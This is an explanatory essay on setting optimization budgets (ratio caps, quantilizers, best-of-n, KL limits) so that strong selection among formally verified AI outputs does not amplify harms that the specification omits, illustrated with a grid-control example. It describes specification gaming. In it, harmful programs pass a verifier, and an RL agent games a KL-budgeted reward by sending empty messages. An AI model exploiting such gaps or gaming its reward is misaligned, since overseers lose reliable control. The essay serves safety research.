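# Setting optimization budgets from base-rate harm and required task performance

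## What is an optimization budget, and why would checked outputs need one?

An optimization budget limits how hard an AI system may select among its possible outputs for a high score. Many systems can produce thousands of candidate answers to one request, score them all and return the best. This usually improves the answer, but it can also turn an output that the system would produce once in a million tries into the one it returns every time. The budget caps this change, measured by comparing each output's probability with and without selection. AI safety researchers have long worried that people leave things out when they write down a goal for a machine, and that a thorough enough search for high scores may exploit those omissions.

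A formal check may not remove the worry. Suppose an electricity grid operator asks an AI to write programs that decide minute by minute which power stations to turn up or down. Separate software, the verifier, accepts or rejects each program, and the operator uses the accepted program that saves the most money. This example is realistic, since *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) named grid balancing as a possible early demonstration for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. Under that plan, a "gatekeeper" would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed guardrails.

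### What a proof covers

The general form of this arrangement comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who define a family of systems with three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. For the grid it would contain the generators, the lines, the demand for power and the uncertainty about each.
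- The **specification** is a formal statement of what an output must satisfy, for instance that the chance of any line carrying more than its rated load stays below some figure.
- The **verifier** supplies a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the output meets the specification relative to the world model.

The phrase "relative to the world model" is important. As Dalrymple points out, a specification of physical safety makes no sense without a model, because it restricts what happens in the environment, and only a model connects a line of code to an overheated cable. The definition requires the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. The model need not cover other effects.

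A harmful program can pass the check if the specification doesn't rule out the harm or the world model doesn't represent it. Suppose the model tracks which districts lose power in a shortage, but the specification limits only the total minutes lost. A program that puts every cut on the same poor district would pass. Or suppose the model treats the neighbouring country's grid as a fixed supply that never reacts. A program could then pass even if it draws power in a pattern that trips the neighbour's safety switches and causes a blackout outside the area the model covers. Both are cases of **uncaught harm**, meaning a harmful outcome caused by an output that passes the check.

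Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties are at Level 3. Any specification below Level 7 may omit something humans want.

They also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe relative to the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million and one step a minute, that lower bound falls to about 59 percent after a year. The value of ε has to hold for the program in use. If engineers estimate it from typical programs and the AI picks a very unusual one out of a million candidates, the estimate may no longer apply.

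### How selection can favour the omission

For example, suppose only ten control programs can pass the check. The **base distribution** gives the probability of each program when the AI produces a single accepted program without searching for a high score. A program's score is the daily saving it produces, in thousands of pounds.

| Program | Base probability | Saving | Uncaught harm |
|---|---|---|---|
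| 1 | 0.20 | 40 | no |
| 2 | 0.18 | 45 | no |
| 3 | 0.16 | 50 | no |
| 4 | 0.14 | 55 | no |
| 5 | 0.11 | 60 | no |
| 6 | 0.08 | 66 | no |
| 7 | 0.06 | 72 | no |
| 8 | 0.04 | 80 | no |
| 9 | 0.02 | 88 | no |
| 10 | 0.01 | 97 | yes |

Program 10 relies on the neighbouring grid. It saves the most because it shifts a cost to a place that neither the model nor the score covers. The **base harm rate**, p, is the probability that one output drawn from the base distribution causes an uncaught harm, here 0.01. An operator who takes whatever program comes first therefore runs a one in a hundred risk, but one who always takes the highest-scoring accepted program gets program 10 every time. This raises the risk a hundredfold, even though the proof is as valid as before.

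This is a version of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the law in relation to proxies for hard-to-define concepts such as "harm", which may match the concept in normal situations but diverge from it under optimization. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is very good at planning. A budget instead limits the optimization and leaves the specification as it is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote, where they require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, to relieve optimization pressure. This helps as long as the operator only cares whether a program passes, but ranking the passing programs by savings again creates pressure to optimize the score.

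Choosing by score can raise, lower or leave unchanged the probability of harm, depending on where the harmful outputs rank. Selection would have removed the danger if program 1 had been the harmful one, and would not have changed the probability of a harm spread evenly across high and low scores. But the operator does not know where outputs with an omitted harm rank. If they did, the specification could rule that harm out. A cap meant to protect against unknown omissions therefore has to hold wherever the harmful outputs rank, including at the top.

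### Measuring selection

Two standard selection methods limit how strongly outputs are optimized for score. **Best-of-n** draws n outputs from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score. A **quantilizer** draws an output at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score.

For the ten programs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the highest-scoring programs that together make up 0.1 of the base probability. Programs 10, 9 and 8 score highest and have a combined base probability of 0.07. The remaining 0.03 comes from program 7, which is half of that program's base probability of 0.06. Dividing each share by 0.1 gives new probabilities of 0.10 for program 10, 0.20 for program 9, 0.40 for program 8 and 0.30 for program 7. The quantilizer never returns programs 1 to 6.

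To say how far this departs from the base distribution, write base(x) for the probability of output x without selection and sel(x) for its probability with selection. A **ratio cap** r is the most by which selection may multiply the probability of any output:

sel(x) ≤ r · base(x), for every x.

A quantilizer satisfies a ratio cap of 1/q, so q = 0.1 gives r = 10. For best-of-n the cap is n, because it can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance in a single draw.

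**Bits of selection**, b, are the base-2 logarithm of the ratio cap r (b = log₂ r), so each additional bit doubles the cap. Choosing from the top half of the distribution uses 1 bit, and choosing from the top 1 percent uses about 6.64 bits.

**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average where the ratio cap is a maximum. It takes the logarithm of the ratio for each output and averages over the outputs that selection actually returns:

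KL = Σ sel(x) · log₂( sel(x) / base(x) ).

With base-2 logarithms the result comes in bits. With natural logarithms it comes in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

Applied to the ten programs, these definitions give the following figures.

| Selector | Average saving | Chance of harm | Largest ratio | Largest ratio in bits | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 53.9 | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
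| Best-of-10 | 76.9 | 9.6% | 9.6 | 3.26 | 2.00 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80.9 | 10% | 10 | 3.32 | 3.02 |
| Best-of-100 | 93.3 | 63.4% | 63.4 | 5.99 | 5.07 |
| Always the highest score | 97.0 | 100% | 100 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

Best-of-10 and the quantilizer have almost the same chance of harm, but their KL divergences differ by a whole bit. Best-of-10 returns middling programs fairly often, which lowers its KL divergence, an average over all outputs, without making program 10 any less likely. A budget of "three bits" therefore means different things under different measures, and anyone who sets one has to say which measure it uses.

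In this example, the quantilizer also achieves well over half of the available improvement in savings at a tenth of the maximum risk. This result depends entirely on the invented numbers. If programs 7, 8 and 9 had saved little more than program 1, moderate selection would have improved savings much less.

### What goes into a budget

Three of the four inputs concern safety. The first is the base harm rate, p. The second is the **number of decisions**, T, which is how many outputs the operator will select and use over the whole period. The third is the **tolerated harm**, D, which is the highest acceptable probability of at least one uncaught harm in that period.

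In the ten-program example, if the operator draws a fresh program every day for a year (T = 365) and does no selecting, the chance of at least one blackout next door is already about 97 percent. An operator who tolerates only a one-in-a-thousand chance could not use this system under any budget. A budget can allow selecting only if p is very small to begin with.

The fourth input is the performance that the task requires. The **base success rate**, s, is the probability that one output drawn from the base distribution does the task well enough. Suppose the grid project pays for itself only if a program saves at least 80. Programs 8, 9 and 10 save that much, so s is 0.07. Without selection, the operator would need about fourteen draws on average to get one such program.

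This raises the questions of how much selection p, T and D allow and how much the task needs, given s. The answers depend on different facts about the system, so the task may need more selection than is allowed.

### Where the idea comes from, and where practice stands

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, which does so without accounting for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would choose at random from the top few percent of actions in some trusted distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take, rather than take the best action, which would make it a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

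MIRI's *New paper* reports Taylor's main guarantee, that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. It also reports that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of distribution, and that they behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The guarantee bounds the expected cost for each value of the fraction q, but the user has to choose the value. The design was not quickly put into practice. In 2024, LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a topic page on a forum that carried much of the later discussion, described it as "more of a theoretical tool" than something one could build.

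Work on verified AI outputs has moved faster, though away from the grid. ARIA's £59 million programme started in mid-2024 with the gatekeeper plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), its director explained that the agency had stopped a planned £18 million effort to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving so quickly that most of the abilities it was meant to produce would soon arrive anyway. The agency put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a second round of funding for physical systems such as grids and is now backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

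The programme's current thesis dates from May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes fleets of AI agents that produce software together with machine-checked proofs, starting with cybersecurity and with control of energy systems among the later targets. The security work has good precedent in an earlier programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which formally verified components held up under sustained attack by expert testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. But those components were not selected by an automated search for the highest-scoring of thousands of passing versions, so their record is weak evidence about the effects of heavy selection.

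Ammann also observes that, as proving becomes easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will have to audit carefully. Several of ARIA's measures address this. The thesis calls for tools that expose hidden assumptions, and for monitors that compare the world model with incoming observations while a system runs. Under a call for proposals on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, each team must state the threats its proofs assume, and a separate group then attacks the finished software. Such measures can lower p by uncovering omissions, but they do not limit how hard an AI may select among the outputs that pass.

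None of these works gives an established method for setting such a limit. Taylor's guarantee starts from a value of q that someone has already chosen. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues requires a bound on the risk of violating the specification, but sets no limit on how strongly a system may optimize among outputs that satisfy it. ARIA's thesis has no budget for selection either. Any value of D depends on an acceptable level of risk, and the thesis lists how the people affected should settle on that level as an open challenge.

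## How much selection does a tolerated level of harm allow?

If the grid operator tolerates harm D over T decisions and estimates the base harm rate as p, the largest safe ratio cap is D/(Tp). This formula holds whatever the uncaught harm turns out to be, but it applies only to a budget stated as a ratio cap. A budget stated as a KL divergence must be far smaller to give the same protection.

### Why a ratio cap limits any harm

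Let H be the set of outputs that pass the check and cause harm. The operator doesn't know which outputs are in H, only that one draw from the base distribution lands there with probability p. Under a ratio cap r, sel(x) ≤ r · base(x) for every output x. Adding up both sides over the outputs in H gives

sel(H) = Σ sel(x) ≤ r · Σ base(x) = r · p.

Selection can therefore make harm at most r times as likely. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is or where the harmful outputs rank, so the bound holds even for harms nobody has thought of. It also holds for outputs that cause harm only some of the time, if the sums weight each output by its chance of causing harm.

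The proof assumes that an output is equally dangerous whether it comes from selection or from an ordinary draw. That assumption could fail if, for example, engineers on the neighbouring grid changed their safety settings in response to the programs the operator now used most.

No smaller bound would hold in general. In the ten-program example, where the harmful program has the highest score, the quantilizer's 10 percent chance of harm is exactly r · p.

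Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use much the same argument for a system that combines several AI models, some of them possibly malicious. Their procedure draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. It usually rejects a candidate that only one model is at all likely to produce, and after R rejections it returns nothing. They prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest models, whichever outputs count as unsafe. If R = 10 and two of three models produce unsafe code once in a billion tries, the combined system does so at most once in 100 million tries, even if the third model plants a vulnerability in everything it writes.

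Kalai and colleagues study harms that inspection provably can't find, such as some messages hidden in images, so they can't use a guarantee that requires a list of harms. They also explain that a guarantee without such a list is worth having when the original risk is minute, because multiplying the risk by ten is then tolerable.

### Taylor's theorems for quantilizers

Taylor's cost theorem extends the bound to costs of any size. If every output x has a nonnegative cost c(x) that the score leaves out, and the average cost under the base distribution is at most k, then a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q has an average cost of at most k/q. The proof is the sum above with c(x) as the weight and 1/q as the ratio cap. The harm rate is the special case in which a harmful output has cost 1 and a harmless one has cost 0.

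Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal under these assumptions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the argument. For any selector, let x* be the output with the largest ratio, r, of its probability under the selector to its probability under the base distribution. If the whole hidden cost falls on x* and equals k/base(x*), the average cost is k under the base distribution, as the theorem allows, but r · k under the selector. So no selector can guarantee an average cost below k times its own largest ratio.

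A quantilizer with q = 1/r matches that guarantee. No selector with the same ratio cap has a higher average score, because a quantilizer raises the probability of the highest-scoring outputs as far as the cap permits before it uses any lower-scoring ones. The quantilizer therefore saved more than best-of-10 in the ten-program example, although both stayed within a ratio cap of 10.

The k/q limit depends on the assumption that costs are never negative. If outputs can also have benefits that the score omits, a low average cost under the base distribution might hide large harms offset by large benefits, and selection could favour only the harmful outputs. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to this case. If the omitted benefit of an output is never more than c, the guaranteed limit on average cost rises from k/q to k/q + (1/q − 1)c. For q = 0.01, that is 100k + 99c instead of 100k. If the omitted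 benefits and costs have no limit, only copying the base distribution exactly has any guarantee.

An operator who uses the chance of harm as the cost avoids this problem, because a probability is never negative. But p then has to include every harm in full, so a blackout next door counts even if the same program prevented one somewhere else.

There is also no guarantee for a selector that can return outputs with a base probability of zero, because the base harm rate carries no information about them. Carey points out that a popular type of design comes close to this by subtracting a penalty for straying from the demonstrations and picking the output with the best total. When there are very many possible outputs, each is extremely improbable, so always returning one of them gives an enormous ratio. Always returning a long control program with a base probability of 10⁻³⁰ uses about 100 bits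 of selection, however ordinary the program looks.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n can cause harm only if at least one of the n draws is harmful. The chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the harm rate is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n · p.

The expression on the left is noticeably smaller than n · p only when n · p is large. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, it is 63 percent, while n · p is 100 percent. With p at one in ten billion and the same n, the two agree to eight digits.

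*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that best-of-n can be this bad. In the systems it studies, a learned safety filter rejects some outputs and the system returns the highest-scoring one that remains. The simplest case has only two possible outputs, both of which pass the filter. The harmful one has the higher score and a small probability ε of being drawn. The system then causes harm with probability exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so about 3/ε draws are enough to make harm 95 percent likely. The filter and the scoring model can both still be very accurate on average, since their typical errors shrink towards zero along with ε.

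In the grid example, n counts only the programs that passed the verifier. If the operator draws 1,000 programs and the verifier rejects 900 of them, the ratio cap for choosing the best of the remaining 100 is 100.

### From one decision to a million

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. Under a ratio cap r, each of the T decisions causes harm with probability at most r · p, so the chance of at least one harm over the whole period is at most T · r · p. To keep this within the tolerated harm D, the operator needs

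r ≤ D / (T · p), or in bits, b ≤ log₂( D / (T · p) ).

The formula doesn't require the decisions to be independent. Each program can affect the conditions in which the operator chooses the next one, as long as the base harm rate never rises above p. But the formula covers only harms that a single output can cause, and harms that need several coordinated decisions require a different calculation.

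Suppose the operator selects a new control program every minute for just under two years, which makes a million decisions. Let the base harm rate be one in ten billion, and let the tolerated harm be 1 percent. The value of p is an assumption here, and estimating such a low rate is a hard problem in its own right. Then:

- Without selection, the chance of at least one harm is at most T · p = 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand.
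- The tolerance is 100 times as large, so r = 0.01 / 10⁻⁴ = 100.
- The budget is b = log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits.

The operator could therefore use a quantilizer with q = 0.01, or best-of-100, for every one of the million decisions.

The budget is calculated by subtracting logarithms. A harm rate of one in ten billion corresponds to 33.22 bits. We subtract 19.93 bits for the million decisions and another 6.64 for requiring a 99 percent chance that none of them causes harm. The remaining 6.64 bits are available for selection. The table shows how the budget changes with each input.

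| Base harm rate p | Decisions T | Tolerated harm D | Ratio cap r | Bits b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 100 | 6.64 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 10,000 | 13.29 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 0.1 | −3.32 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10³ | 0.01 | 100,000 | 16.61 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 0.001 | 10 | 3.32 |

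A tenfold change in any input moves the budget by 3.32 bits, which is half the operator's budget in the first row. The budget is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of p. If the true base harm rate were 10⁻⁹ and the operator still used a ratio cap of 100, the limit on the overall risk would be 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

Deciding less often gives the operator more bits only if p grows by a smaller factor than T shrinks. Choosing a program every hour instead of every minute divides T by 60, which adds 5.9 bits if p stays the same. But a program that runs for an hour probably has more chances to do damage than one that runs for a minute. If this makes p 60 times as large, the gain disappears.

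The union bound itself is only slightly conservative at low tolerances. If the million decisions were independent, a harm rate of 10⁻⁸ for each would make the overall chance of harm 0.995 percent, compared with the 1 percent in the calculation. The difference grows as the tolerance rises. At D = 0.5, independence would justify a ratio cap about 39 percent higher, which allows roughly half a bit more selection.

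### When the budget is zero or negative

A budget of zero bits means r = 1, so no output may become more probable than it is in the base distribution. Since the probabilities add up to one, no output can become less probable either. The operator therefore has to sample programs from the base distribution, and the harm from doing so already equals the tolerated level.

A negative budget means that r is below 1. No selector that always returns an output can meet such a cap, because its probabilities would add up to less than one. In the table, a base harm rate of 10⁻⁷ gives r = 0.1. With independent decisions and no selection, the operator would run a risk of about 9.5 percent, against a tolerance of 1 percent. The operator could comply by using a randomly drawn program for only a tenth of the decisions and leaving the grid on its existing controls for the rest, as long as those controls are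 safe. For the ten programs, with p = 0.01, a year of daily decisions and a tolerance of one in a thousand, the budget is −11.8 bits.

The risk may be acceptable even when the budget is negative, because the union bound gives only an upper limit. If harms cluster, for example because they all arise in one rare weather pattern in which almost any program would fail, the chance of at least one harm could be far below T · p. The operator would need evidence of such clustering to rely on it.

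### Setting a cap from recorded data

Designers of AI systems rarely derive their limits this way. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conformal Policy Control* that the allowed divergence from a safe system is typically a setting to tune. Users know how much risk they would accept, but they have to enter a limit on divergence instead, and they learn how the two are related by trial and error.

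Their own method starts with the level of risk the user declares tolerable. It requires a safe system, a record of that system's outputs and which of them broke a constraint, and a second system optimized for performance. The method caps the second system's probabilities at a multiple of the safe system's and rescales them to add up to one. It then estimates how often the capped system would break the constraint by reweighting the record, so that an output the capped system would produce five times as often as the safe system counts five times. The estimate includes a margin for the next, unseen output. The method raises the cap step by step and stops before the estimate exceeds the declared level.

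This can allow much more selection than the formula D/(Tp) because it uses evidence about where the violations fall. If most violations are among outputs that the optimized system avoids anyway, the cap can be high. The formula's cap must hold even if all of them are among the highest-ranked outputs.

But the evidence exists only if violations are common enough to appear in the record. In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues set the tolerance at 20 percent. In another, a test modelled on the design of biological molecules, more than 80 percent of the optimized system's proposals soon became infeasible. Tolerances somewhat above 60 percent gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the system wasted fewer trials. These results are encouraging for frequent and visible failures, but they offer little help with a harm that occurs once in ten billion outputs, because no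 ordinary record would contain it.

Anyone who adapts the method to enforce a ratio cap also has to account for the rescaling. If capping removes half of the optimized system's probability, rescaling doubles what remains, so the largest ratio may be twice the cap the user set.

### Budgets stated in KL divergence

Many developers limit or penalize KL divergence instead of the largest ratio. To see what such a limit guarantees, sort all outputs into harmful and harmless, and keep only the total probability of each group. This can't increase the KL divergence, according to a standard result called the data-processing inequality. So if selection raises the harm rate from p to h, its KL divergence from the base distribution is at least

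kl(h, p) = h · log₂(h/p) + (1 − h) · log₂( (1 − h)/(1 − p) ).

This is the binary KL divergence, the KL divergence for a choice between two outcomes. To guarantee a harm rate of at most h, the operator must set the KL limit no higher than kl(h, p).

In the running example, a tolerance of 1 percent over a million decisions allows a harm rate of h = D/T = 10⁻⁸ per decision, and p is 10⁻¹⁰. The formula gives about 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ bits per decision. A better proof could not raise this figure, because a selector that makes every harmful output 100 times as likely, and all the others very slightly less likely, has exactly this KL divergence and reaches the tolerated harm rate.

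A budget this small rules out almost any useful selection. Pinsker's inequality limits how far two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. Here, it means selection could change the probability of any group of outputs by at most about 1.3 in 10,000. If 7 percent of programs save enough money without selection, at most 7.02 percent would do so with it.

Best-of-100 meets the ratio cap of 100, but its KL divergence is far above the KL budget. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. For n = 100, this bound is 3.62 nats (5.2 bits), about 100 million times the budget.

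Earlier papers had treated the expression as the exact value of the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence never exceeds one bit but the expression grows without limit. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) extends the upper bound to a wider range of systems and shows that the bound is exact when scores vary continuously and each output has its own score.

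Few of the outputs that best-of-100 returns come close to its ratio cap of 6.64 bits, which is a 100-fold increase in probability. An output that outscores 99 percent of the others becomes only about 37 times as likely, and only outputs at the very top become nearly 100 times as likely.

The next table compares what each limit guarantees for a single decision when p is 10⁻¹⁰.

| Selector or limit | KL in bits | Ratio cap in bits | Highest possible harm rate |
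|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 5.2 | 6.64 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Any selector with KL of at most 5.2 bits | 5.2 | none | 0.18 |
| Any selector with KL of at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ bits | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | none | 10⁻⁸ |

Best-of-100 is safe enough in this example, but its KL divergence doesn't show this, because another selector with the same KL divergence could cause harm in 18 percent of decisions. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low while a few very improbable outputs become enormously more likely. For example, a selector could behave exactly like the base distribution 999 times in 1,000 and return a harmful output the remaining time. Its KL divergence would be only 0.022 bits, less than a two-hundredth of that of best-of-100, yet it would cause about a thousand harms in a million decisions.

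A system trained to get the highest average score under a KL limit might end up close to this if a few harmful outputs had extremely high scores. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) supports the concern with a theoretical result about AI agents that must stay close to an imitation of a trusted policy. In the paper's setting, only a fairly tight KL limit prevents such an agent from getting nearly the maximum reward.

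A ratio cap of r implies a KL divergence of at most log₂ r, as Prinster and colleagues note, but a KL limit implies no ratio cap. A budget therefore has to specify which measure it uses. If "at most six bits" referred to the ratio cap, it would allow only 64 draws and forbid best-of-100. If it referred to KL divergence, it would permit best-of-100 along with far more dangerous selectors.

Developers who train with a KL penalty can sometimes also obtain a ratio cap. They try to maximize the average score minus λ times the KL divergence in nats, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution, which Beirami and colleagues also give, multiplies each output's base probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by M, no ratio can exceed e^(M/λ). A ratio cap of 100 then requires λ to be at least M/4.6, or about 2.2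 for scores between 0 and 10. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so the developer would still have to check the ratios of the finished system. If the scores have no upper limit, the penalty gives no ratio cap.

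## How should a budget be spread over many decisions?

The formula D/(Tp) counts only harms that a single output can cause, and the probabilities of these harms add across outputs. Other harms require a combination of several outputs. The ratio caps multiply across those outputs, so a cap that looks strict for one decision may give almost no protection over a long series of decisions.

### Harms that need several outputs

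Suppose the neighbouring grid can absorb badly timed demand for a few minutes, but fails if ten control programs in a row draw power from it at the worst moment. One percent of programs in the base distribution draw power at that moment. None of them does any harm alone, so the base harm rate p doesn't count them. If the operator samples ten programs independently, the chance that all ten are badly timed is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

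A ratio cap of 100 on each decision allows selection to raise the chance of an awkward program from 1 percent to 100 percent every time, so the chance that every program is awkward can also reach 100 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would produce this result if the awkward programs saved the most money.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its outputs, each conditional on the ones before it. If selection raises each of these probabilities at most r-fold, it raises the probability of any m outputs in a row at most rᵐ-fold. In bits, the caps add up, so ten outputs capped at 6.64 bits each allow 66.4 bits in total, a factor of 10²⁰.

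| Ratio cap on each decision | Bits per decision | Highest chance that all ten are awkward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10 | 3.32 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50 | 5.64 | 0.1% |
| 63 | 5.98 | 1% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 100% |

Lowering the cap from 100 to 63 reduces the budget by two-thirds of a bit per decision and makes the worst case a hundred times less likely. But to choose that cap, the operator would have to know that the harm takes ten steps and that 1 percent of programs can serve as a step. If the figure were 2 percent, a cap of 50 would already allow certain harm. If the steps are correlated, even a much lower cap can fail. For example, if a common cause such as a cold spell led the base system to produce ten awkward programs in a row once in a million runs, a cap of 4 would be enough to make the sequence certain.

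Short chains of rare outputs are less of a worry. Suppose a harm requires three programs in a row of a kind that the base system writes once in 100,000 times. Over a million decisions, the base system causes the harm with a probability of about 10⁻⁹. A cap of 100 on each decision lets this rise by a factor of a million, to one in a thousand, which is still a tenth of the operator's 1 percent tolerance. The dangerous cases are long chains of fairly ordinary choices, which a list of suspicious single outputs would miss.

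### Why quantilizers do badly in repeated games

MIRI reported Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent faces the same kind of choice many times. One explanation is that the ratio caps multiply across the choices.

A user could apply a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to each round separately. The expected harm from a single round is then at most 10 times its base rate, but for harm that depends on twenty rounds together, the bound rises to 10²⁰ times the base rate. Much of the method's usefulness comes from the same multiplication. A chess program that always picks from the best tenth of the moves a certain player might make could play a forty-move game that the player would produce once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, and so beat them easily.

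Alternatively, the operator could rank complete sequences and sample from the best tenth. The factor-of-10 limit then applies to every harm, including harms that take many rounds to cause. But these sequences are hardly better than average, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out over many rounds. In the ten-program example, the base system saves an average of £53,900 a day. Sampling from the top 1 percent of year-long sequences of daily programs raises that average to only about £55,700. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 applied to each day separately saves £97,000 a day, but it does so by using the harmful program 10 every day.

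*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a simple model in which a sequence has m independent parts, each scored between 0 and 1, and its total score is their average. The number of draws that best-of-n over whole sequences needs to raise this average by ε grows exponentially with mε². For 1,000 parts and a gain of 0.2, the paper's inequality implies more than 10³⁴ draws for an even chance of reaching that gain. Selecting each part separately takes far fewer draws. If every part scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, two draws per part raise the expected average from 0.5 to 0.75, regardless of the sequence's length.

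But selecting part by part reduces only the number of draws. The paper also shows that ideal reweighting gives the same trade-off between score and KL divergence whether it is applied to parts or to whole sequences. For the 1,000 parts that score 0 or 1, any selector that raises the average from 0.5 to 0.7 has a KL divergence of at least 119 bits over the sequence, and its largest ratio, in bits, must be at least as high. Maintaining the same average improvement over longer sequences therefore requires a total budget that grows in proportion to their length. The paper acknowledges that language models don't produce independent parts with additive scores, so the exact numbers won't carry over to them.

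### A cap on the whole sequence

A cap that covers coordinated harms follows from the earlier proof if the operator treats everything the system does over the period as one very long output. Let P be the probability that the base system, running without selection, causes at least one uncaught harm of any kind in that time. Under a ratio cap R on whole sequences, the chance of harm is at most R · P, so the operator needs

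R ≤ D / P.

In the running example, P is at most about 10⁻⁴ if coordinated harms add a negligible amount, which gives R = 100. The cap on each decision is also 100, but R has to cover all the decisions made over almost two years.

Spread evenly over a million decisions, the 6.64-bit budget allows a ratio of only 1.0000046 for each, so if 7 percent of programs save enough money without selection, at most 7.00003 percent would do so with it. The operator would do better to concentrate the budget on a few important decisions. One way is to count log₂ n bits for each use of best-of-n and draw single programs once the 6.64 bits are used up. The budget covers one best-of-100 or two best-of-10s. The guarantee holds whichever decisions the operator picks, even if the choice depends on earlier outputs, because the product of the ratios never exceeds R.

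### How KL divergence adds up

KL divergence follows a similar rule, called the chain rule. The divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of the divergences at each step, with each step's divergence averaged over the histories that selection produces. A limit of 0.1 nats per token (a word or part of a word) therefore allows 25.6 nats over a 256-token reply.

Beirami and colleagues apply this to systems that write a response in blocks and take the best of n candidates for each block. The total KL divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times their bound for a single use of best-of-n. They point out that such a system in effect scores exponentially many complete responses. They also note that it generally needs only about a tenth as many candidates to reach a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence.

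*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives upper bounds on KL divergence for a working system that chooses among candidate blocks of 16 tokens. The bound for a whole response is 2.87 nats with two candidates per block and 27.73 nats with sixteen. The bound for choosing among sixteen complete responses is only 1.84 nats. These figures imply about fifteen blocks per response, so with sixteen candidates per block, the system generates around 240 blocks but selects from 16¹⁵, or about 10¹⁸, possible combinations. The ratio cap is then 60 bits, compared with 4 bits for sixteen complete responses.

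An average per step can also hide where the selection happens. In an experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, an AI played a teacher in conversation with a simulated student and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it used most of the budget in the first few messages to switch to sending empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and each earned a neutral score of 0.5. After a few empty messages, the base model assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget.

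When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the KL divergence per token fell, but empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence. The experiment also shows a weakness in caps on single decisions, which rely on the base harm rate never rising above p. A few selected outputs at the start can lead to a situation that the base system would rarely enter, and harmful outputs may be much more common there.

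### What counts as one decision?

An AI agent that repairs software may take a thousand steps to finish one job. If it completes the job a hundred times and submits the best version, the ratio cap for the job is 100. If it instead picks the better of two options at every step, the cap for the job is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, even though the budget per step is only 1 bit. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that scoring each step of a model's reasoning improves results more than scoring only the final answer, so developers have good reason to select in small steps.

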